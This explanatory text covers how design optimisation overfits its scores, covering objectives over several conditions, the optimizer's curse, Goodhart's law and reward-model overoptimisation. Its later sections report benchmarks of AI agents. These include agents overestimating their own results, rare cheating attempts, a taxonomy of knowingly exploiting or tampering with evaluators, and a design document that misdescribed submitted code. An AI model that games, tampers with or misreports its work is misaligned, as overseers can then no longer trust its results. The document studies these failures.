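### Scores that combine several conditions

Let f(x, c) be the drag of design x under condition c, or any other quantity to minimise. A *multipoint* objective, like Drela's, is a weighted sum over r chosen conditions:

F(x) = w₁f(x, c₁) + w₂f(x, c₂) + … + wᵣf(x, cᵣ).

An *expected-value* objective averages over all conditions according to how likely each one is, given by a probability density p(c):

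F(x) = ∫ f(x, c) p(c) dc.

A *worst-case* or *minimax* objective counts only the condition in which the design performs worst:

F(x) = max f(x, c), over all conditions c in a chosen range.

The choice between them can change which design wins. Suppose an aircraft spends 80% of its time at cruising speed and 10% each at a lower and a higher speed. The table gives the drag of three possible wings in arbitrary units.

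| Wing | Low speed | Cruise | High speed | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | 16 | 9.4 | 16 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 11 | 9.3 | 11 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10 |

A search that tests only cruise picks wing A. A search that ranks the wings by expected value picks wing B, which has 12.5% more drag at cruise than A, and one that ranks them by worst case picks wing C, which has 25% more than A.

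A multipoint objective needs one simulation per condition for each candidate, so testing under six conditions takes about six times as much computing as testing under one. Someone must also choose the conditions and their weights, which Drela found hard to do without experience of similar problems. In his two-condition search, he gave the higher lift coefficient twice the weight of the lower one because performance there mattered more.

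Optimizing a design's expected value requires knowing how often each condition occurs, which may be unclear for a new product. The program also has to estimate the expected value from a limited number of simulations. If it picks conditions at random, halving the typical error takes four times as many simulations. The resulting design may perform badly in rare conditions, because they contribute little to the average.

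A worst-case objective needs a range of conditions but no probabilities. However, the program must search for the worst condition again for each candidate, because it can differ between designs. Testing every combination of ten speeds, ten weights and ten temperatures takes 1000 simulations per candidate. The result also depends heavily on the chosen range, since one extreme condition can determine the whole design.

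*Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology* (2026) gives an example of how much nominal performance a robust design can lose. It compares an airfoil optimised for a range of speeds and angles with airfoils optimised for single conditions. In a test at Mach 0.722 and an angle of 2.887°, the airfoil optimised for Mach 0.725 and almost the same angle had a lift-to-drag ratio of 66.4, compared with 53.4 for the original airfoil. The airfoil optimised for Mach 0.728 reached only 51.5, so a difference of less than 1% between design speed and test speed was enough to make it worse than the original. The robust airfoil reached 56.7, which was 15% below the best result but still better than the original.

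Sometimes the conditions conflict so strongly that a compromise improves only one of them. In *Multiobjective Aerodynamic Design Optimization of the NASA Common Research Model* (2025), the best compromises for a wing with two cruise conditions reduced the drag coefficient by 0.0045 to 0.0050 in one condition and hardly changed it in the other. Engineers can also turn a condition into a constraint. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes minimising drag at one Mach number while limiting it at another. Engineers then don't need to choose a weight, but they must choose the limit and still simulate the second condition.

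A surrogate can evaluate a design at extra conditions with very little added computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) uses a pretrained model to predict an airfoil's performance at many conditions without running a separate flow simulation for each. The search may then favor designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates, instead of designs that perform well at the tested conditions but poorly between them.

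### How many conditions are enough?

With more shape variables, an optimiser can alter smaller features, so Drela suggested increasing the number of tested conditions in proportion to the number of variables. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved a version of this claim in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*. With fixed conditions and weights, a multipoint search with m free variables needs at least m + 1 conditions to avoid designs tuned to those conditions.

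The proof starts from the best design x*, where no small change in any variable improves the weighted sum:

w₁∇f(x*, c₁) + … + wᵣ∇f(x*, cᵣ) = 0.

Here ∇f is the list of derivatives of f with respect to the m variables. Because the weighted derivatives add up to zero, any one of the r lists follows from the others, so together they span at most r − 1 dimensions. If r is no larger than m, there is at least one direction d in the design space that is perpendicular to all of them. A small step of size t in that direction changes the drag under the tested conditions only by an amount proportional to t². Under an untested condition c, the change is generally proportional to t:

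f(x* + td, c) ≈ f(x*, c) + t d·∇f(x*, c).

Stepping in the right direction along d therefore reduces drag under c while barely increasing it under the tested conditions. The search does not favor that step because the score does not include c.

The proof shows that the design could still be improved between the tested conditions, but not that it performs badly there. Li and colleagues optimised a standard airfoil, the NACA-0012, using 20 variables and four speeds between Mach 0.7 and 0.8. As expected, the result had a dip in drag at each of these four speeds, but its drag was at least 46% lower than the original airfoil's at all 24 speeds they checked, and 81% lower on average. The NACA-0012 probably left much more room for improvement than the DAE-11, which Drela had designed for its task. The simulation also left out the air's viscosity, so a real airfoil would not show such large reductions.

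Worst-case objectives have a similar weakness if they cover only a few fixed test conditions. Li and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, an optimum of the weighted sum also satisfies the optimality conditions of a suitably weighted worst-case problem. Switching from a weighted sum to a worst-case objective therefore does not remove the need to test enough conditions.

One remedy is to change the tested conditions during the search. Li and colleagues tried a method by Huyse and Lewis that still tests only four speeds in each step but shifts them slightly at random. A bump that helps at only one exact speed then loses its advantage in the next step. The final design had no dips at particular speeds, and drag fell by at least 50% everywhere and by 83% on average. Jakobi's robot simulations varied between trials for the same reason.

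Li and colleagues' method adjusts the weights so that each step reduces drag by about the same percentage at every tested speed. It produced smooth airfoils with as few as three speeds, but the average drag reduction was only about 70%, and the four-speed version reduced drag by just 1.4% at one speed. Using fewer shape variables is another option, though Drela warns that the right number is hard to know and that too few may exclude much better designs.

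### Practice cases and hidden cases for AI agents

Language model agents can also tune a design to the cases they test. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance the agents lose on other cases. The benchmark, published by the company Mercor, has 26 tasks in software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing. An agent has 4 to 18 hours per task and receives a starting solution, documentation, and practice material such as examples or test cases. A separate program then scores its final solution on hidden cases, which the agent cannot inspect or test against. Cole and colleagues describe these as cases an engineer would expect from the task description.

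A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% is a ceiling set for each task, usually an estimate of what is achievable. Each of the fourteen models attempted every task eight times, for 2912 attempts in total. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 44.2%.

On 21 of the tasks, the researchers could also score the practice cases, so they measured the *deployment gap*, the score on practice cases minus the score on hidden ones. Every model scored higher on the practice cases, by an average of 18 points. The gap was between 10 and 22 points for 13 models and 35 points for Gemini 4 Argon. Deliberate cheating is unlikely to explain much of it, since an audit found attempts in only 1.3% of runs.

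After each run, the same model read the log and forecast the run's hidden score. All fourteen models overestimated it, by 21 points on average. They predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. Their 80% confidence intervals contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs.

### An aircraft and ten buildings

In the aircraft task, an agent designs an electric aircraft as a parametric CAD model and sets its operating parameters. It has eight hours, a brief, a working starting design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code. It can measure parts with a limited set of bench tests, write its own models of the physics, and make twelve practice flights, but it cannot run the simulator used for the final score. That simulator flies the finished aircraft on autopilot 34 times across three missions, with different winds, build variations and mechanism conditions. Of 112 attempts, only one, by Claude Fable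 5.2, reached the score ceiling.

The practice flights deliberately differ from the hidden ones, and scores on them averaged 13 points higher. Scores depended on more than the number of flights. In a follow-up with Claude Opus 5.5, the agent always used all twelve flights and usually stopped soon afterwards. When the researchers told it that it had sixteen hours instead of eight, it spaced the same twelve flights further apart, worked for 8.9 hours instead of 2.5, and scored 11 points higher. It may have learned more from each flight by doing more analysis in between.

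In the concrete-building task, the agent has four hours to improve a program that chooses the dimensions of reinforced-concrete frames. The final test applies the program to ten hidden buildings of 6 to 20 storeys, with different shapes, materials, uses and wind exposure. A design earns points for low cost only if it passes structural and detailing checks based on a Brazilian building standard. To get the maximum score, the program must produce a frame for each building that costs 0.37% less than the best-known design.

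The practice buildings come from the same distribution as the hidden ones, and the average gap was only 3 points. That gap is hard to interpret because one set may be easier than the other. Cole and colleagues therefore compared the agents' gap for six models with the gap for the best-known designs on the same buildings. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. About half of this excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

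More checking did not help when it used the same cases. The researchers took 192 finished solutions to the concrete task and a software task and gave agents another hour to improve each one. In one version, they told the agents to test every change on the practice cases and keep the original unless a change did better. These agents kept the original in 18% of runs, compared with 3% in the other version, but their hidden scores were no better. Across both versions, 92 solutions got worse on the hidden cases, and in 80 of these the practice score stayed the same or rose. Similarly, retesting Drela's first airfoil at a lift coefficient of 1.25 would not have shown how it performed at other lift coefficients.

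### Choosing among eight attempts

Practice scores are more useful for comparing attempts than for predicting how well an attempt will perform. For each model and task, Cole and colleagues chose the attempt with the best practice score and compared its hidden score with those of a random attempt and the attempt that turned out to be best. The table shows the results for the five physical engineering tasks and for all 21 tasks, averaged over the models. The "share kept" is the fraction of the improvement from a random attempt to the best one that remains when the attempt is chosen by practice score.

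| Task | Random attempt | Best on practice cases | Best in hindsight | Share kept | Deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 29.1 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 83% | 13.2 |
| Concrete buildings | 24.8 | 36.5 | 40.5 | 74% | 3.1 |
| CAD parts from drawings | 21.5 | 24.9 | 26.6 | 68% | 19.3 |
| CAD parts with packaging variants | 29.6 | 43.2 | 50.4 | 66% | 19.2 |
| CAD parts from 3D scans | 26.0 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 35% | 10.3 |
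| All 21 tasks | 25.8 | 32.2 | 38.0 | 52% | 17.6 |

Choosing attempts by practice score keeps, on average, about half of the possible gain. The aircraft task keeps 83% despite a 13-point gap between practice and hidden scores, because most designs that did well in practice flights also did well in the hidden ones. Practice scores can therefore be much too high and still rank attempts in roughly the right order. Across the 21 tasks, however, those with larger gaps usually kept a smaller share of the gain. In a task on detecting faults in machine bearings, every attempt had a perfect practice score, so the scores couldn't be used to choose between them.

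Choosing the attempt with the best practice score also failed for Gemini 4 Argon on the three CAD tasks, where that attempt did no better on hidden cases than a random one. In the drawing task, Argon's best attempt rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 out of 1 on a hidden flange and zero on a hidden bracket. The hidden parts were of the same kinds as the examples but had details the examples lacked.

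Making several attempts takes time that an agent could spend on one longer attempt. In a test with two models on five tasks, a single full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than whichever of two half-length runs had the higher practice score.

### How far the 18 points generalise

Cole and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks. About 400 proposals passed the automated checks, and 26 made it into the benchmark. They rejected a task if a leading agent averaged two-thirds of the way from the starting point to the ceiling over three attempts. They caution that the low scores result partly from this filter and do not describe typical engineering work.

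The filter may also have widened the deployment gap. Agents tend to score well on a task when good practice results carry over to the hidden cases, so the filter is more likely to reject such tasks and keep those with misleading practice cases. A company that gives agents routine design work might therefore see a smaller gap, though the study does not measure this.

Two tasks with gaps of 67 and 70 points also raise the average from 12 to 18. Their practice data come from different machines or regions than their hidden data. A gap in such tasks does not necessarily mean that an agent overfitted, since the hidden cases may be harder for any solution. The forecasts are better evidence of poor judgement, because the models predicted too small a drop even though the prompt included the difference between practice and hidden cases.

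The hidden score is also a proxy, because its 34 flights are simulated and vary only the conditions that the task's designers thought to include.

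## Why more search widens the gap between score and quality

Missing constraints, simulator flaws and untested conditions let a design score better than it deserves. But even if the evaluator is right on average, the winner's score tends to be too high, because an error in a design's favor helps it win. The more candidates a search compares, the larger that error is likely to be in the winner's score.

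### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect for any process that estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate. The proof is short. Write each design's score as its quality plus an error, s = U + e, and suppose that the error averages zero for every design. Let w be the design that wins and b the design that is really best. Then s(w) ≥ s(b), because w won, and U(w) ≤ U(b), because b is best. Subtracting gives

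s(w) − U(w) ≥ s(b) − U(b).

The right-hand side is the error of one particular design, so it averages zero. The winner's error is never smaller than this error and is larger whenever the wrong design wins, so its average is above zero.

Suppose three designs are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then 0.85 too high on average. If each design is better than the next by 1, the excess falls to 0.54, because the best design gets the highest score 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) give the 0.54 figure in a correction to their paper, replacing the original 0.22, which came from a faulty simulation. The excess is therefore largest when the leading candidates are almost equally good, which is common late in a search.

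### The best of N candidates

The growth of the gap is easiest to calculate if quality and error are independent standard normal variables. The search picks the highest-scoring of N unrelated candidates. Let m_N be the average of the largest of N independent standard normal values.

The variances of quality and error add up to 2, so scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the winner's average score is √2·m_N. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of any given score, and the winner's average quality is √2·m_N/2 = m_N/√2. The last column of the table gives m_N, the winner's average quality if scores had no error.

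| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Score minus quality | Best quality available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

More search widens the gap here, but it also finds better designs. It can even make up for a noisy evaluator. The design with the highest of a million noisy scores has a quality of 3.4, slightly more than the 3.2 a perfect evaluator would find among 1000 candidates, but less than the 3.9 it would find among 10,000.

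Selecting by score keeps m_N/√2 of a possible m_N, or 71%, for any number of candidates. Practice scores kept 52% in OWE-Bench, which in this model would mean that the error variance was about 2.7 times the variance in quality.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result depends on how rare large errors are. In a normal distribution, they are extremely rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so an enormous error is much more likely.

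Suppose quality is still normal, but the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which an error twice as large is about eight times as rare. Almost all of a score of 20 must then be error, because an error of 20 occurs about once in 7000 designs, while an even split would require a quality of 10, which is practically impossible. At a large score s, the average quality is about 4/s, which is 0.2 at a score of 20 and 0.04 at a score of 100. With normal errors, it would be s/2. As the search grows, the average quality of the highest-scoring candidate falls, from roughly 0.8 with ten candidates to about 0.16 with 10,000 and 0.03 with a million.

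Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result for a search that accepts any design above a threshold score. If the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted designs approaches the average of all designs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that when the error follows a power law and has a thicker tail than quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top-scoring designs.

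Engineering quality usually has an upper limit. For example, no wind turbine can extract more than 59.3% of the energy in the wind that passes through it. Once a search gets close to such a limit, any further rise in the score must be error, even if the error distribution has a light tail.

Even with light-tailed errors, more search can stop improving quality if the size of the error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exact for very good and very bad designs, but designs with quality between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but mediocre designs with lucky errors take nearly all the top places. Kwa and colleagues say the winners' average quality approaches 0 in the limit. Their numbers actually give 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, but either way the average stops rising.

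### A region where the simulator is wrong

A simulator's largest errors are often on bad designs, such as the checkerboards in topology optimisation. Suppose the score is exact everywhere except in one region that contains one design in 10,000. Designs in this region have a quality of −5 and a score of 10, while quality elsewhere follows a standard normal distribution. The table shows averages over many searches that pick candidates at random.

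| Candidates | Chance of reaching the faulty region | Winner's score | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1000 | 10% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.7 | −1.7 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

Average quality peaks at about 400 candidates and then collapses, while the average score keeps rising. Each individual search returns a good design until it reaches the faulty region and a bad one from then on, so its quality drops suddenly rather than gradually.

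A gradient-based optimiser can reach such a region with far fewer candidates than random sampling, so the number of candidates is a poor way to compare how far searches have gone when they use different methods.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

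*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. Their simple model uses normally distributed errors, for which quality still improves. The same mechanism produces much worse results when errors are heavy-tailed.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a search reaches designs where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Sometimes the model was too simple from the start, like a surrogate that fits a straight line to a wing's lift at small angles. In other cases the relationship changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above the speeds they were built for. A bar that becomes thin enough to buckle is a similar case. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat,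 because Bayesian statistics can correct for it, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because the change is sharp.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure, or on something connected to it, breaks the measure's link to the goal. Wind speeds at an empty site predict how much power one turbine would produce there, but a large wind farm slows the wind. Someone can also change the measure directly, such as by lengthening a stent to lower its percentage shortening.

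*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. A supplier paid by test results may likewise design to pass the test. An ordinary optimiser has no goals of its own, so its exploits belong to the other three kinds.

### Attributes that the score leaves out

An error-free evaluator can still cause harm if its score covers only part of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this must happen under certain conditions. In the paper's model, quality depends on several attributes, but the score depends on only some of them. Increasing any attribute improves quality but uses more of a shared, limited resource. The search starts from an existing state and continues until the score approaches its maximum.

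In a simplified example, a designer splits 100 euros between a pump's efficiency and its corrosion protection. The benefit of each is the natural logarithm of the euros spent on it. Quality is the sum of the two benefits, but the score counts only the efficiency benefit.

| Euros for efficiency | Euros for corrosion protection | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
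| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

Optimisation helps at first because the original pump design puts too little money into efficiency. After the midpoint, each step takes money from the attribute where it would improve quality more. The final step in the table raises the score by only 0.01 but lowers quality by 4.6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. This may be harmless if those values are acceptable. Their second theorem covers cases where, for every level of quality, the set of feasible states with at least that quality is closed and bounded. Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction then makes the result infeasible or bad. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete score eventually takes quality below any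 chosen level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, there is some incomplete score and some path of optimisation that avoid this outcome.

Many engineering problems come close to meeting these assumptions. Mass, money, space and energy are shared resources, and corrosion protection, spare strength and access for maintenance all use some of them. The cantilever lost its resistance to buckling because the material that prevented buckling also added weight.

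Other problems do not satisfy the assumptions:

- If a missing attribute doesn't compete with the score, the search has no reason to reduce it. Two paints of equal weight and cost can differ in colour, for instance.
- If a missing attribute improves together with the score, the search improves it too. A lighter bracket often needs less metal and therefore costs less to buy material for.
- If the score is a target, such as a fixed output voltage, the search gains nothing by taking more resources after it meets the target.
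- If the parametrisation or a stated constraint sets an acceptable minimum for the missing attribute, the damage stops there.

The theorem also describes an endpoint, and a real search with a limited budget may stop while quality is still rising.

One remedy in the paper is to hold every missing attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. The limits on the redesigned stent did this for its lumen and volume of metal. But an engineer who could list all the missing attributes could also have put them in the score. The other remedy is to change the score as the design changes, as engineers do in the outer loop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest scoring the attributes with the highest *sensitivity* at each stage, meaning those that gain the most quality per unit of resource used. For the pump, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by the euros already spent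 on it. Efficiency should therefore take priority when only 20 euros have gone to it, and once each attribute has 50 euros, moving money between them gains nothing. This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the steps are small, the search never wastes resources, and a person can judge the sensitivity of every attribute, including those that no program measures.

### Measured overoptimisation curves

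A rise and then fall in quality during a search is hard to measure in engineering, because each data point would require building and testing a design. The best-known measurements come from language models. Developers train a *reward model*, a surrogate for human judgement, on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its score to improve the language model's answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose score counted as true quality. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, generated n answers to each prompt, and picked the answer with the highest proxy score. Average quality relative to an unselected answer followed

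R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how strongly the selection changes which answers are chosen, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at about 1400 answers and fall back to its starting level only at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

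Larger proxy models and more training data both gave better results, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. Gao and colleagues point out that normal errors independent of quality cannot explain the fall in quality, since quality would then rise steadily with the score. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers because they are better, and continue to do so when extra length no longer helps.

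Kwa and colleagues later tested whether the scores from two open reward models had heavy tails. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous and the tests could not rule out rare extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues think overoptimisation probably occurs because answers with large scoring errors also tend to be bad, as in the faulty region of the simulator.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula R = d(α − β ln d), which Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, also described these results well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

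The newest measurements address how far a search should go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected from up to 8192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In their theory, the best possible gain grows roughly as

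√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is d² in the formula above, or about ln n − 1. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, and the data give no information about the quality of any others. Searching harder cannot overcome this limit. Since K grows with the logarithm of n, ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many candidates.

Extra data helps only a little. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula with √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and one with ln M explained 99.0%, so the fits are too close to choose between them. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%.

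All these studies used another language model to measure quality, and none involved engineering designs. Their formulas and constants may not apply to a stent or a wing, because engineering simulators make different kinds of errors.

### What the usual remedies need to know

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but it helps only if quality eventually falls. With independent normal errors, stopping early saves computing time but gives a worse design. In the faulty-region example, stopping at 400 candidates is best on average, but calculating that requires knowing how common and how bad the faulty designs are. If the region were ten times rarer, the best stopping point would be about 3000 candidates. Aouad and colleagues located their peaks with the gold model, which has no equivalent in an ordinary design loop. The closest substitute is to check the leading design periodically with an independent,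 more accurate evaluation and stop when its results no longer improve. A sudden jump in the best score is also a reason to inspect the design, although a smaller exploit may cause no visible jump.

Shrinking replaces each score with an estimate closer to the average. If quality and error are independent and normal, and the error averages zero, the best estimate is

average + (score − average) × Var(U)/(Var(U) + Var(e)).

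Shrinking scores toward the average requires knowing the typical quality of such designs, how much it varies, and how large the scoring errors are. Shrinking makes the forecast for the top design more realistic without changing the ranking if all scores are equally noisy, but it can change which design ranks first if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose designs of a certain type have an average quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Design A scores 10 with an error standard deviation of 3, and design B scores 8 with an error standard deviation of 1. Shrinking gives estimates of 6.5 for A and 7.4 for B, so B is the better choice.

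Past results can supply these numbers. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the variation in quality from a whole group of results. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply shrinkage to online experiments, where companies tend to launch versions whose benefits were overestimated. Such companies may run many comparable experiments, but an engineering team often has only a few past designs that it has both simulated and measured.

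Repeating the simulation cannot replace those measurements, because every repetition leaves out crimping in the same way. Rebuilding a stent on a new mesh shows only how much the score varies with the mesh. The shrinking formula also fails for heavy-tailed errors. With the t-distribution above, it would estimate a quality of 5 for a design that scores 20, but the actual average quality at that score is about 0.2. To correct for this, an engineer must know how common very large errors are, and a thousand ordinary test cases will probably not include an error that occurs once in 10,000 designs.

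Limiting the search means keeping it close to designs engineers already understand. Training methods for language models often subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's answers depart from the original model's. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. A generator can leave nearly all its proposals unchanged and rarely produce one whose score is far too high, which raises the average score by any amount with almost no penalty.

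A hard limit, such as a trust region, excludes distant designs, so it does not have this weakness. The engineer must still know how far the evaluator remains accurate, and that distance may differ between variables. For example, a bracket may be safe when made 10% longer but buckle when made 10% thinner.

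## AI agents as designers: what they know and when they cheat

The calculations so far assume that a search uses no information except the score. A language model also brings engineering knowledge, which could narrow or widen the gap between score and quality. A model that has learned about stents and gearboxes might produce designs that meet requirements nobody stated. But it can also read code and manuals, so it might find flaws in an evaluator faster than random changes would. Dharna and colleagues argue that the large pretrained models behind today's agents have not removed the old failures and can "supercharge" them.

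### Do agents meet written requirements?

An agent that often breaks written requirements is unlikely to be reliable about unwritten ones. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine fields, from robotics to analogue circuits. Each task gives a model the goals and limits, and a simulation or test script checks the design it returns.

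The tests covered GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3 and DeepSeek-R1, some at more than one level of reasoning effort. The best, o3, met all the requirements in 34% of attempts, and GPT-4o did so in 16%. No model passed any analogue-circuit task. Results also varied between attempts. Of the tasks that o3 passed at least once in three attempts, it passed 61% all three times.

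Guo and colleagues classified the errors of three models by hand. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 36% were violations of explicitly stated constraints and 31% were gaps in engineering knowledge. Another 11% came from applying a memorised or textbook solution that didn't suit the task, compared with 19% for o4-mini. Background knowledge can therefore cause a model to miss a requirement as well as help it meet one.

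Feedback helped a great deal. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 passed almost 60% after ten rounds in which it received its earlier designs and their test results. But this feedback doesn't show when a design breaks an unstated requirement.

These models are now old, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. EngDesign also states its constraints, so it tests only whether models can meet requirements they are given.

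### Designing without a simulator

*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 tasks in computer architecture, the design of processors, memories and the links between them. In one setting, agents could submit designs repeatedly and see the simulated results. In another, they had no simulator and had to choose a design using only a description of the task and its workload. The table gives the average performance of valid designs relative to a standard design, which counts as 1. The two columns on the right cover the setting without a simulator.

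| Agent | Performance with feedback | Performance without simulator | Tasks on which it beat the standard design | Submissions within the hard limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 | 1.21 | 65% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 | 0.61 | 25% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 | 0.72 | 35% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 | 0.45 | 30% | 47% |

Three of the agents were almost equally good when they had feedback, but only GPT-5.5 beat the standard designs on average without it. Five of the tasks differed only in how a group of processors had to exchange data. GPT-5.5 changed its method to suit the exchange, while the other three agents used the same method every time.

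GPT-5.5 also made plausible mistakes. In a task with eight processors connected in a ring, it tried a method with fewer steps, but the simulated time rose from 15,775 cycles to 64,772 because messages had to travel further around the ring. It then returned to the original method and tuned it, which cut the time to 10,188 cycles. The simulator exposed the mistake because it modelled distance. Otherwise, the method with fewer steps might have scored better.

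Agents were best at following precise constraints that a program could check. One task allowed only 256 bytes of storage for a policy that decides which data a processor's cache should discard. An ordinary program can use more memory than the chip would have, so Wang and colleagues wrote a checker that counts every bit the policy stores. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worked out that the limit allowed one bit for each of the cache's 2048 sets, and its design passed the check. But the processor ran about 6% slower with this design than with the standard policy.

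The agents were poor at predicting which of their designs were good. When they had no simulator, 56 of their 80 final designs ran and met the hard limits, but 31 of those 56 were worse than the standard design, and the agents had predicted an improvement for 19 of those 31. Each agent attempted each task only once per setting, so small differences between agents mean little.

### Knowing about a requirement without acting on it

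OWE-Bench comes closer to testing unstated requirements, because an engineer would expect its hidden cases from the task description. The deployment gap shows that agents often fail to prepare for these cases, and lack of information doesn't seem to be the main reason. Cole and colleagues ran five models on all 26 tasks with and without web search. Search changed the average result by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Few agents used it unprompted, so the researchers told two models to study earlier work before writing any code. The agents then searched in 79 of 80 runs, but they scored no better than agents given the same instruction without web access.

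The agents often had the relevant ideas without the web. In a review of runs that used the web, 180 ideas from web pages reached a finished solution, and 132 of them also appeared in the same model's offline runs. According to the logs, agents in about half of all runs named a risk that their work would not generalise, but their forecasts for those runs were just as overoptimistic as for the rest. In one data-storage task, Claude Opus 5.5 never tested an unusually large first batch at full size, and Cole and colleagues list this among the main reasons it lost points.

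The agents therefore have useful engineering knowledge but apply it unreliably, as GPT-5.5 did when it picked robot components without explicit constraints. The wording of the task also matters, as the stent prompt without physical context showed. Even the hidden test cases can't cover a requirement that nobody has thought of, because somebody had to write them.

### Three ways to get an undeserved score

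The claim that skilled agents are better at finding flaws covers three different acts:

- *Unknowing benefit:* an agent proposes a design that scores well because of a simulator flaw, with no sign that it has noticed the flaw. Nothing in the published account of the floating solar panels suggests more than this. An evolutionary algorithm can do the same.
- *Knowing exploitation:* an agent discovers that the evaluator is wrong or incomplete and uses the flaw to raise its score. For example, it might note that a simulator ignores weight and then delete a structure's supports.
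- *Tampering:* an agent changes the evaluator, falsifies its output or tries to recover hidden answers. It may not need to produce a real design at all.

An agent's conduct is in question only if it tampers or knowingly exploits a flaw in the simulator. If it benefits from a flaw without knowing it, engineers should repair the simulator. If it exploits the flaw knowingly, they should also recheck its other work, because it may do the same with another evaluator.

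An agent that knowingly exploits a flaw in the evaluation can produce the same design as one that benefits from the flaw unknowingly, so engineers need the agent's commands and notes to tell the two cases apart. Even these records may be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues report a run in which Gemma 4 31B's design document described a simple method for predicting a program's next step, but the submitted code combined two methods and chose between them. The agent may have misrepresented its design, or changed the code without updating the document.

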